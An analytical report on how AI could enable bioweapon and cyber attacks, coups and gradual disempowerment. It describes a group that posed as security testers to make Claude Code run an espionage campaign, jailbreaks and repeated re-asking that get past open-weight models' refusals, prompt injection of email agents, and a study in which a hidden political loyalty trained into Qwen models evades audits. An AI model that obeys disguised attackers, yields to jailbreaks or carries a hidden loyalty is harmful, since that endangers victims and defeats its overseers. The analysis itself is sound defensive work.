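The developer of a hosted model can hinder an attacker in several ways. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic lists classifiers that check requests in real time, controls on who gets exemptions, rewards for people who report weaknesses, a rapid response when someone defeats the safeguards, and protection against theft of the weights. A provider can also look for suspicious patterns across many conversations and close an account.

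These safeguards make the model less useful to honest biologists. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the model's blocks on biology requests by about 85%, because too many had been false alarms. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledged that this left Fable unsuitable for professional biology research and promised to give trusted biologists fuller access.

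Safeguards can also fail. In Zhang's trial, which used hosted models from 2025, 89.6% of the people with AI gave no sign of trouble getting past them. Some may have met refusals without mentioning them, and the questions came from tests rather than a real attempt to make a weapon, so the result doesn't prove that the safeguards did nothing. It also predates the restrictions on Fable. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a plausible wrong answer may deter an attacker better than a refusal, which reveals the safeguard and prompts the user to look elsewhere. But a wrong answer could also mislead a legitimate scientist mistaken for an attacker.

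The provider of an open-weight model loses all of these options once someone downloads the model. Hong's participants used models without safety classifiers, so their access was closer to that of someone with a modified open-weight model than to that of an ordinary customer.

Safeguards on hosted models therefore protect mainly against misuse of abilities that open-weight models don't yet have. Open-weight models trail the best hosted ones by months, not years, so a hosted model's refusal delays some attackers more than it stops them. The delay is still useful if governments and companies use it to strengthen barriers at later stages of an attack, for example by screening DNA orders more thoroughly, since those barriers work whichever model the attacker used.

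### If machines did the laboratory work

In all of these trials, a person had to do any lab work. Remote laboratories let customers send instructions over the internet and have staff or machines carry out the experiments. If such a laboratory could handle a whole project, an attacker would no longer need to learn the manual skills that Hong's participants lacked, and the skill stage would depend on physical production instead of chat.

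Parts of this are already possible. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5 had improved a standard laboratory procedure over several rounds of experiments with Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity company. In *LabApprentice* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 wrote and ran the programs that controlled a robot and laboratory instruments. People still designed the experiments, operated the bench and judged the results. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that AI agents now beat the median expert on laboratory-automation tasks. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not apply once novices have such tools.

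For now, the use of AI in physical production increases the threat, but an attack doesn't require it because a skilled person can do the work by hand. This channel would matter most to an attacker who had a good plan but no training and no skilled accomplice. Closing it could be enough to stop that attacker, even if a downloaded model had supplied all the knowledge.

The operator of a remote laboratory could also intervene by checking who its customers are, examining their orders and refusing to run experiments, much as the provider of a hosted model can refuse requests. An attacker might hide the purpose by splitting the work among several laboratories, so operators would need to share information to see the whole project. An attacker who bought the robots would avoid these checks, just as someone who downloads a model's weights avoids the provider's, but would still have to get the equipment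 and materials from suppliers who might become suspicious.

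## Which channel would large cyberattacks depend on?

An AI agent can do most of the work of a cyberattack because the attack can take place entirely on computers, whereas a biological attack eventually requires someone to do laboratory work. The agent also gets quick feedback on whether an attempt worked, while a novice growing cells may wait days to discover a mistake.

The closest channel for large cyberattacks is firm workflows, because a hacking group that hands routine work to a coding agent is using AI much as a software company does. Both use it to read unfamiliar code, find mistakes and run tests. If the group then needs fewer hackers, this becomes labor substitution, though the attacks would look the same to victims. AI amplifies the threat but isn't required, since people carried out damaging cyberattacks long before they had AI. Consumer chat adds little beyond help with deceptive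 e-mails.

As with biology, the access route matters more than the channel. An attacker can use a coding agent through a hosted service, download an open-weight model, or steal a model that only its developer has.

### The 2025 espionage campaign

The most detailed public account of such an attack is Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). In mid-September 2025, the company detected a group using its coding agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic describes the group as sponsored by the Chinese state, and it confirmed that a handful of the break-ins succeeded.

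Human operators chose the targets. The group's software divided each attack into small technical jobs that looked legitimate on their own, and gave them to copies of Claude. The operators told Claude that they worked for cybersecurity firms and were testing defenses. Claude mapped networks, found weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them and sorted the stolen data by its intelligence value. The operators stepped in mainly to approve a break-in, the use of stolen passwords, or the final choice of what to take.

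Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, the agent worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. If each intrusion needs ten minutes of attention for every four hours of agent work, one person could in principle supervise 24 at once. The group relied overwhelmingly on open-source security tools, which anyone can obtain, so its main advantage was this gain in scale.

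Claude also made the work harder by reporting passwords that didn't work and presenting public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results. These were errors of 2025 models, and newer models probably make fewer of them. The whole account comes from Anthropic, which saw only the activity on its own service and cites the case as a reason for defenders to use AI too.

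Anthropic spent ten days mapping the campaign, banning the group's accounts as it identified them and notifying affected organizations where appropriate. A ban does not stop a group that can switch to another model.

Later cases are less well documented. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) mentions reports that suspected Chinese attackers had used autonomous tools against several government bodies in an Asian country by mid-August 2026. Booz Allen is a US government contractor with a commercial interest in the subject. The malware catalog Malpedia lists 37 group labels for Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report, but some of those groups may have used Claude for something other than hacking.

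Attackers already use AI widely, but not necessarily to attack in new ways. In *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, Sanabria (2026) saw good evidence that criminals use AI to improve deceptive emails, copy websites and carry out parts of attacks. He had seen no increase in the use of zero-days, which are flaws unknown to the software's maker. His best guess was that attackers still make enough money from flaws that are several years old.

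### Why Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated attacks on software without human help. The company gave it only to selected organizations, through Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) explains that the aim was to give defenders a head start before attackers had similar models. Participants found more than 10,000 security flaws in critical software. Anthropic treated access as the deciding factor, since the same skill that helps a company repair its software would help a criminal break into it.

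Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examines whether Mythos Preview was as large an advance as Anthropic claimed. It distinguishes finding a flaw from exploiting one, which means working out how to use the flaw to take over a program or steal data. On a combined index of about 15 benchmarks, most of which test exploitation, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the previous trend (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead.

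The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. At 21 notable organizations, the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded in May was 262% above the 2025 baseline. But Glasswing included up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos Preview, so some of the increase may come from much more searching. When Mythos Preview examined curl, a heavily audited code library that other AI tools had already checked, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage was more in raising fewer false alarms and judging which flaws mattered.

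OpenAI later made a similar choice. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that the company planned to release its Astra model broadly but initially limit the model's strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers.

Some commentators think the restrictions on Mythos achieved little. Lambert, who writes about open models, argued in early autumn that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos's weights in April. He expected more attacks, but not a new level of danger. His evidence was that a comparable open-weight model, GLM-5.3, had been available for over a month without much visible change. A wave of critical vulnerability disclosures followed, which people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Lambert largely stands by the claim but admits he is nervous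 about it.

The comparison with GLM-5.3 is weaker than it looks because Glasswing participants had already spent months finding and repairing flaws when its weights came out. A calm September therefore doesn't show that April would have been calm. The October disclosures don't measure harm either, because defenders also disclose flaws to fix them.

### How long the head start lasts

A new cyber ability usually appears first inside a developer, then in a hosted model with safeguards, and later in a model that anyone can download. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) estimated the time between the last two stages. It found that GLM-5.3, made by the Chinese company Z.ai, scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. At that rate, an ability that appeared in a leading closed model in January would be available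 to download in July or August.

Government testers have found similar intervals. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), estimated a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested one of the same models. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) updated the comparison in December.

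| Tester | Open-weight model | Closed model at a similar level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated network attacks | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI, cyber tests | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| AISI, newer simulated attacks | Kimi K3.1 Pro (weights in November 2026) | Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) | About 5 months |

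These figures start from the closed model's release, so they leave out the time when only its developer had the ability. They also don't measure how much damage the ability could do. A steady six-month lag becomes more dangerous if both the closed models and the models that trail them keep improving.

Safeguards largely stop mattering when the interval ends. Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks to strengthen its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In simulated tests by Fasano and colleagues, simple techniques still got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but failed against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but AISI also met little resistance from the open-weight models it tested. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a task, asking again a few times was enough to get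 it to comply.

The interval helps defenders only if they can repair their systems before it ends. Suppose a closed model finds a flaw in hospital software on January 1, and an open-weight model could find it on July 1. If the manufacturer needs two months to write a fix and hospitals need another five to install it, attackers have all of July to exploit the flaw.

The fix itself can shorten this time by showing attackers where the flaw was. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, used GLM-5.3 to study security fixes for Firefox that developers had published but not yet delivered to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six Firefox releases for roughly $1,000 each. In the hospital example, attackers could start on March 1, when the manufacturer published the fix, five months before the hospitals finished installing it.

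### Stolen and copied models

Theft could eliminate the defenders' head start. A thief who copied a model's weights would have its abilities immediately, perhaps before any customer did, and could run it without the developer's monitoring. If nobody noticed the theft, defenders would keep planning as if they had months left.

A stolen model would probably reach fewer attackers than an open-weight one, because the thief would have reason to keep it secret and would need expensive computers to run it. But one government with a powerful model could do more damage than thousands of petty criminals. A model that is good at breaking into networks could also help its user steal a better one.

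A rival can also copy some of a model's abilities by distillation, without access to its weights. This means training another model on its answers, which the rival can collect through ordinary hosted access. An April 2026 White House memorandum stated that unauthorized copies made this way don't match the original's full performance. *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (Lebovic, 2026) replies that this is no longer consistently true, citing the cyber abilities of GLM 5.1 as an example. Restricting a model to trusted users would also make distillation harder, because outsiders could not collect its answers.

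### The cryptographic findings of December 2026

Research can create a hazard before anyone releases a model. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that each had discovered, during tests of unreleased models, that certain cryptographic methods used to secure the internet have mathematical weaknesses. These flaws have always existed, but an attacker could not use them without knowing about them.

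The channel was automated research in cryptography, and the access route was use inside the developer. Chatbots and office software played no part. Closing every channel outside the developer would not have removed the hazard. Human mathematicians might also have found the same weaknesses eventually.

The companies told the US government about their findings first, restricted access to them and tightened security around their most capable models. They are withholding their methods and did not name the affected algorithms. They say there is no immediate threat to the public, and that the weaknesses don't affect the US government's newer post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics. CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'* (2026) describes the statement as a strong sign that no cryptographic collapse is imminent.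 Outsiders cannot check this without the details.

An earlier sign of what models could do came in July, when Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two new attacks. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and the other targeted a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither affected systems in use.

A cryptographic weakness can take longer to repair than a faulty program, because everyone who relies on the algorithm has to replace it. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected the move to newer standards to take several years, but now plan to finish in the first half of 2027. Smaller organizations may take longer. Secrecy protects those organizations only until someone leaks the findings or another laboratory reproduces them. If the usual lag on cyber tasks also applies to cryptography, which nobody has established, another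 laboratory could do so within months of the models' release.

### Better defenses and more targets

Legitimate adoption of AI strengthens defense. Epoch AI cites a report by Palo Alto Networks, a security company that took part in Glasswing, that frontier models did a year's worth of penetration testing (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) in under three weeks. Defenders can also use AI to replace old code. *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (Rescorla, 2026) describes how developers used an Anthropic model to move Bun, a tool for running JavaScript, into a safer programming language in less than two weeks.

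Rescorla nevertheless thinks attackers have the advantage for now. They have tools similar to the defenders', are likely to find the same flaws, and need only one that a defender hasn't yet repaired. Programs contain a finite number of flaws, so defenders might eventually remove most of them. But AI-written replacement code may have flaws of its own, and engineers can't carefully review huge amounts of it.

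Adoption also gives attackers more targets. An AI agent that reads e-mail may obey instructions that a stranger has hidden in a message, and Rescorla notes that nobody knows how to prevent this completely. The damage depends on what the agent is allowed to do. One that only summarizes messages might leak them, while one that can make payments might send the attacker money. Firm workflows can therefore increase the threat both by equipping attackers and by making victims easier to exploit.

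### What would turn attacks into a catastrophe?

In August 2026, more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, warned that organizations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) lists hospitals and water treatment plants among the likely targets. Many attacks on such places would be serious, but they would be catastrophic only if essential services failed faster than people could restore or replace them.

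Cyberattacks can do much more harm if they happen at the same time. Suppose attackers disable 100 water plants in a year, and a repair team needs three days to restore each one. If the attacks are spread evenly over the year, fewer than one plant is out of service on an average day. If they all happen on the same morning and there are only ten repair teams, the last towns wait 30 days for water. AI could make simultaneous attacks easier because one operator can supervise many agents. A flaw in software that all the plants use would make them easier still.

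The attacker would also have to want a lasting collapse. Spies usually want to stay unnoticed, and criminals want victims who can pay. A government at war, or a group that wanted mass deaths, would have more reason to cause one.

Such an attack requires computers that control physical equipment, which power and water systems have had for decades, so the victim doesn't need to use AI. AISI tests models on Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system. Epoch AI reports that Mythos Preview completed it in three of ten attempts, while every other model tested had failed. AISI's simulations have lacked the active defenders that a well-protected network would have, so the result doesn't show that the model could disable a real plant.

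AI in the victim's systems would still make a catastrophe more likely. If many plants relied on the same model, one trick might work against all of them. Recovery would also be harder if the plants had dismissed the people who knew how to run the pumps by hand.

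## Through which channels could a small group use AI to seize power?

A small group trying to seize a country could gain most from AI when nobody else has it, or when the AI running the army and the ministries obeys that group alone. Biological and cyber attacks, by contrast, become more likely as more people get hold of a capable model. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make this argument in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), and Davidson defended it in an interview with Filan (2025), *46 - Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. He ranks the threat of such coups second only to AI takeover and ahead of AI-assisted bioterrorism, though he hadn't studied that comparison closely. He reasons that few people want everyone dead, but many want more power, and some of them will control a great deal of AI.

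The most important channels are labor substitution and physical production in armies and government agencies rather than in ordinary firms. One version of the threat also needs automated research, and consumer chat is incidental to the threat as a whole.

### What a coup needs from other people

A coup is an illegal seizure of state power. In a military coup, officers use their troops to overthrow the government. In an executive coup, a leader already in office removes the checks on that office one by one, for example by filling the courts with loyalists. Davidson says military coups are very rare in established democracies. He is less confident about executive coups, and cites Venezuela as a healthy democracy that became authoritarian this way.

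Plotters have always needed soldiers, officials and experts to cooperate. Suppose a president needs 50 commanders to carry out an illegal order, and each is 90% likely to obey. If they decide independently, the chance that all 50 obey is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. If AI systems that always obey replace 45 of them, only the other five could refuse, and the chance that all five obey is 0.9^5, or about 59%.

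Real commanders, however, watch one another. Davidson draws on the political scientist Naunihal Singh, who argues that troops mostly want to avoid a bloodbath and end up on the winning side. Plotters therefore try to convince everyone that the coup has already succeeded. They capture a radio station and announce that the generals support them, and if nobody objects, people start to believe it.

A minority can win this way, and Davidson thinks the same would work with machines. He told Filan that it would be enough if 10% of an automated force secretly obeyed the plotters and the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis. An army could therefore be vulnerable long before it is fully automated. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026), which models how civilians could lose control of a state that relies on AI, uses Singh's work more cautiously, taking from it only the claim that visible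 signs of control influence whether units comply.

### Open loyalty, hidden loyalty and exclusive access

Davidson and his coauthors describe three ways in which AI could replace this cooperation.

A leader could openly deploy AI workers and soldiers that follow the leader's orders. In Davidson's example, the United States is rushing AI into its military because of tension with China, and the president insists that military robots obey the commander-in-chief. Critics object that this would make a coup easy, but the president has enough supporters to prevail. Once the robots are in service, the president can order them to clear protesters, which human soldiers might have refused. Davidson believes such an army would violate the spirit of the US Constitution, but isn't confident that the text forbids it.

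This mechanism requires labor substitution because it works by replacing people who could refuse. A robot that replaces a soldier also falls under physical production. The leader doesn't need an especially clever AI system or a secret plan.

People inside an AI company could instead train a model with a hidden loyalty, so that it covertly serves them while appearing to work normally. For the plot to succeed, the government would then have to adopt the model widely (labor substitution) or use it to build the systems that control its weapons (physical production). Automated research would make the training easier, but people could do it without that help.

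With exclusive access, the group has far stronger AI than anyone else and uses it for strategy, hacking or weapons design. AI companies have this advantage by default, since they can use a model before they sell it, or never sell it. If a group with worse intentions had made Anthropic's and OpenAI's cryptographic findings, it could have kept them for its own use. Stix and colleagues warn that very fast progress inside one company could let it accumulate power undetected and disrupt democratic institutions.

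Exclusive access depends on internal deployment, and on automated research to create a large lead. The group would still have to turn that lead into power over a country. Davidson thinks the lead's most obvious use would be finding ways to get loyal AI into the government and army, which would involve the other two mechanisms. A group with superintelligent AI might instead build its own drones in automated factories, but he considers that much more speculative. He also expects AI to become good at political strategy later than at coding or mathematics, because strategies are hard to score in training.

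| Mechanism | Who could use it | What it depends on | Who might stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open loyalty | A head of state | Labor substitution and physical production in the army and agencies | Courts, legislators, officials who buy the systems |
| Hidden loyalty | People inside an AI company | Secret training at the developer, then labor substitution or physical production in government | Auditors, colleagues, military contractors |
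| Exclusive access | Company executives, or officials who take over an AI project | Internal deployment and automated research, then some way to turn the lead into force | Rivals with similar AI, staff who learn of the plan |

Coups happened long before AI, so coups in general don't require any of these channels. Closing the labor substitution and physical production channels in government would stop the first mechanism and nearly all of the second. Exclusive access would then work only if the group could raise its own force or use its advantage to win a conventional power struggle.

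### Government use cuts across the channels

A ministry can use AI in all five channels. An official might ask a chatbot to explain a regulation. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026) describes a program in which the US Defense Department is using AI to help manage classified material, which could be a firm workflow or labor substitution. A military laboratory could use AI to improve AI, and a drone squadron counts as physical production.

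Consumer and business adoption figures measure little of this. In them, an army of 100,000 robots under one headquarters would count as a single organization using AI. Even a good survey of government agencies would need unusual questions about which roles have been automated, whom the machines obey, and who can change their instructions. The roles matter because soldiers who use AI to fill in forms can still refuse an order, whereas automating only the guards around the capital may leave too few soldiers there to block a seizure of power by refusing.

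Some uses of AI could matter more than they seem to. A hidden loyalty would be useful to plotters in a system that helps decide which documents stay secret, because the system could help conceal their plot. It would also be useful in a system that writes military software. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's guidance on using AI to develop software took effect on September 8. There is no evidence of a hidden loyalty in either kind of system.

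### Would rivals keep each other in check?

Arms manufacturers could be dangerous too, but Davidson knows of none that used its own fighter planes to seize power. He tells Filan this is because state-trained soldiers operate the weapons and because the state buys from several manufacturers, which would all have to collude. Autonomous weapons would not need those soldiers, and a single dominant AI company might not need to collude with anyone.

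Today there are several leading AI companies, and open-weight models trail them by months. This protection against exclusive access could weaken, because, as *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out, a small lead can grow even if everyone follows the same path. Suppose a company is six months ahead of its rival. If capabilities double every year, the company always stays about 1.4 times ahead. Now suppose the first doubling takes 12 months, the next 6, the next 3 and the next 1.5. After 18 months the leader has doubled twice and the rival once, so the leader is twice as capable. After 22.5 months it is nearly five times as capable, though the rival is still only six months behind. Whether progress could accelerate like this depends on the bottlenecks in AI research, which are disputed.

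Rivals offer much less protection against open loyalty. Even if the president's opponents had equally good AI, they couldn't install it on robots that the government controls. Their AI could advise a court to block an order but would have no authority to block it.

States can also divide their own forces, as governments that fear coups have long done, so that no armed organization can seize power alone. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* argues that the same approach could work for AI, but only if no single coalition can disable every means of recovery. Suppose a country has three robot forces, each running a different company's model, and any one of them could restore the elected government. If all three receive their software updates from the same office, plotters need to capture only that office. Foreign hackers could also try to capture it, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes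 that a cyberattack on an automated army could hand its weapons to the attacker.

*Compute-Sovereignty Capture* observes that AI makes the state more capable but leaves its leader dependent on AI agents and the companies that supply them. A president who replaced generals with a hosted model could lose control of the army if the provider switched the model off. The remaining check on the president would be a few engineers and executives, who might refuse to help or might want power themselves.

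### Could the plotters keep it secret?

Open loyalty needs no secrecy. Davidson regards this as an advantage for a president, who can claim a legitimate reason for every step.

A hidden loyalty is much riskier for those who create it, because an auditor might discover it years later if someone has kept a copy of the model or its training data. Davidson thinks current models are too unreliable for a company to be confident of hiding a loyalty in them. He also doubts that a general model would control weapons directly. Its developers would instead have to use it to design hundreds of specialized military systems that all remained under their control, while contractors and security staff looked for flaws.

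*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, by Lamerton and Roger (2026), tests part of this problem. They trained three sizes of the open-weight model Qwen-2.5 to favor a particular politician. When a user held extreme views and acting on them would benefit the politician, the model encouraged the user to act, even violently. Otherwise it behaved like a normal assistant. The loyalty appeared in about 70% of the conversations meant to trigger it, at most 2.5% of those where the user lacked such views, and at most 1% of those where a different politician would benefit.

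The researchers then questioned the models with five standard techniques, playing auditors with different amounts of knowledge. They found the loyalty only when the auditor knew which politician the model served. Even then, the best technique worked in 17% of attempts. An automated auditing agent also struggled to tell the altered models from normal ones.

Inspecting the training data worked better. An AI monitor that read samples of it could pick out harmful examples even when they made up only about 3% of the data, though it raised more false alarms as the share fell. But a developer planning a coup would control the training data and could hide or replace it. The models were also small, and encouraging a violent user is far simpler than helping to run a coup. The experiment shows that a government can't rely on questioning a model it buys. The researchers did not inspect the models' internals,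 so the experiment provides little evidence that a hidden loyalty would survive such an inspection.

Companies can make such a plot harder by separating the team that shapes a model's final behavior from the team that tests it. Davidson thinks the people who shape the behavior are best placed to insert a loyalty, but they would need the testing team's code to train the model to pass the tests.

The plotters would also have to trust their AI, because if it were misaligned, the coup would turn into an AI takeover. Filan argues that a company able to give a model a hidden loyalty should worry that the model has a hidden aim of its own, and that even a 5% chance of this would make a coup a bad bet for executives who already live comfortably. Davidson replies that companies may accept a similar risk whenever they release a model, and that training a model to serve them needn't make it more likely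 to be misaligned. He agrees, though, that plotters would want to push their AI into the military faster than its rivals, so a company worried about misalignment would hesitate.

### Are armies too slow to automate?

The US military adopts new technology slowly. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* criticizes "the lagging pace of acquisitions and procurement of innovative technologies." This delay gives courts and legislators time to notice what military AI systems will be able to do.

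The government is trying to remove that delay. In June 2026, President Trump told the military and national security agencies to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). On September 30, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command to put the military's scattered drone programs under one four-star headquarters. A November 30 memo calls for the command to begin operating by October 1, 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Such a command needs approval from Congress, but according to the memo, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if no legislation comes.

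Buying more drones doesn't in itself remove the people who could refuse orders. A pilot flying a drone remotely can still decline to fire on a crowd, and the crew can refuse to arm it. The plan's effect on coup risk will depend on how many of those people remain and how many organizations can direct the drones. A single headquarters is efficient in a war, but it also means plotters need to capture fewer places.

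### Resistance from outside

A military government can lose power after a successful coup if the people it needs to run the country stop cooperating. Davidson recalls that this happened in Ghana, where a military government became so unpopular throughout society that it gave power back to a more democratic one. AI might replace the people whose cooperation such a government needs, as well as its soldiers.

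A few thousand machines under the plotters' control might be enough to occupy a capital, but surviving a general strike would take far more automation, because AI would have to run ports, hospitals and power stations. Replacing workers with AI across the economy therefore amplifies the threat by making stolen power easier to keep, and it could also reduce the state's need for workers and taxpayers without any coup. Until AI can do this work, plotters would still depend on people going to their jobs, though many might do so out of fear. Davidson expects a president who seizes power to use as little force as possible, because the new order is easier to maintain if it looks legitimate.

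### Human control, but by which human?

The best-known commitments on military AI concern human involvement in military operations rather than a small group's seizure of power. In November 2026, after Trump met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said both had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Neither government has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Critics at a Washington hearing in September had already warned that AI may select targets faster than people can check them (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

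Even a perfect version of the agreement would do little to prevent a coup, because it requires only that a human be involved in major military decisions. A president who ordered loyal robots to surround the legislature would meet that requirement while acting without anyone else's cooperation.

The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a US Senate committee's June draft of the annual defense bill. The draft would require human supervision, manual control and records of how a weapon selected its targets, and it would ban AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon. The records could help investigators after an illegal order. But the draft emphasizes commanders' control of their weapons, which a disloyal commander would want, and it is less specific about domestic surveillance than several rival proposals.

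Programming robots to refuse illegal orders would help more, but if most of an automated army responds to a crisis by doing nothing, the tenth that is loyal to the coup's leaders in Davidson's example still wins. To stop such a coup, some of the other machines would have to defend the elected government, and someone would have to decide in advance how those machines should identify that government.

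## How would replacing human labor cost people their influence?

Kulveit and colleagues argued in January 2025 that people could lose their influence over society simply because employers and governments gradually stop needing them, even without a coup or a disobedient AI system. Every step could be legal, and the employer or ministry taking it could have a sensible reason.

This threat requires AI to replace workers. If AI helped workers without replacing any of them, a general strike would still stop the economy, and governments would still rely largely on workers' taxes.

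### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues think people keep economies and governments working for them partly through deliberate acts, such as voting, striking or boycotting a company. People also have influence without intending to, because those in power depend on their work. A factory owner who doesn't care about the workers must still pay them enough to come back tomorrow, and a dictator still needs police who turn up. This second kind of influence is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

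Governments and companies have often treated people horribly, but Kulveit and colleagues claim only that there was a limit, because a system that failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed. AI workers and soldiers could remove that limit. They make a parallel argument about culture, but that argument depends more on chatbots and AI-made media than on AI replacing workers.

### From lost work to lost income

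Pay for labor has made up about 60% of US economic output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Companies therefore sell mostly to people who earned their money by working, and they make what those people want.

Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to break this circle. A firm can copy an AI worker for the price of the computing power, while a person needs years of training. Employers also pay social contributions and follow safety rules for people but not for software. Once AI can do a job well enough, a firm that keeps its staff out of loyalty has higher costs than rivals that automate. Automation also speeds up when people expect it, because students avoid the jobs they think AI will take and firms stop training beginners, which later leaves fewer skilled people to hire instead of AI.

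Workers could lose influence this way while getting richer. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year and workers receive 60. AI raises output to 400, but labor's share falls from 60% to 20%. Workers now receive 80 units, more than before, but companies have less reason to care what they want because their share of all income is smaller. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. Absolute disempowerment would mean that people struggle to meet basic needs, for instance because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

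Wages might give no early warning. In a model the paper adapts from economists Korinek and Suh, wages rise while AI takes over some tasks, then collapse before it has taken over all of them. People who do the remaining tasks are scarce and valuable until AI can do those too.

### From lost income to weaker votes

States have needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues cite historical research that traces public schooling and wider political rights partly to this need, because a state that wanted productive workers and motivated soldiers had to offer them something in return.

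If most tax revenue came from AI companies, a government would gain less by educating people and risk less by ignoring them. AI could also replace officials who use some discretion in applying laws. It could replace police and soldiers who might refuse an order, which makes automated armies useful to coup plotters. If AI also drafted and interpreted the laws, they might become too complex for people to challenge without AI's help.

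Elections could continue while AI replaces human labor. But a government that ignores an election result today risks strikes, unpaid taxes and officials who won't cooperate. If none of those could hurt it, only rules that the government itself enforces would protect the vote.

In the same month, the economist Carvalho (2025) separately described a similar danger in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*. He explores a future in which human-level AI concentrates the global economy and breaks democratic institutions. He treats this as a tail risk, meaning an unlikely but very damaging outcome.

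### How the losses feed each other

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the connections through which voters might correct the government, and the government might correct the economy, can also carry harm in the other direction. As AI companies earn more, they can spend more on lobbying. Friendlier laws let them replace more workers, and a government that relies on their taxes becomes reluctant to restrain them. The tobacco industry used its money for decades to influence both laws and public attitudes, and an AI industry that did most of a country's work would be much larger.

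Repairing one part can also weaken another. If the state supports everyone who has lost a job, people have an income again, but they now depend on a state that no longer relies on their taxes.

None of this requires misalignment, because people could end up with little say over the overall result even if each AI system did exactly what its owner asked.

### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, reach a similar conclusion by comparing AI to oil. Countries that depend on oil or minerals often neglect their people, because their income doesn't depend on having an educated population. Economists call this the resource curse. Drago and Laine argue that states and companies with AI able to replace workers would have an even stronger incentive to neglect people, because an oil state still needs some workers and will one day run out of oil.

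Drago and Laine argue that a state that gains nothing from educated citizens has little reason to pay for schools, even though parents may well want human teachers. They are answering the common claim that some jobs, such as teaching, will survive because people prefer a human.

The two accounts differ over who ends up with the power. Drago and Laine mostly expect it to go to the people who control AI companies and states, at least for a while. Kulveit and colleagues also take seriously the possibility that nobody would have it, because AI systems would make too many decisions too quickly for any owner to follow.

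The resource curse isn't automatic, even in oil states. The Intelligence Curse cites research comparing Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which had similar resource income per person and were both desperately poor around 1970. By 2010, child deaths in Oman had fallen from 159 to 9 per thousand births, while infant deaths in Equatorial Guinea had fallen only from 263 to 109. The same research partly attributes the welfare systems of Oman and most Gulf monarchies to their rulers' fear of revolt, which gives rulers a reason to look after people even when the state's income comes from a resource.

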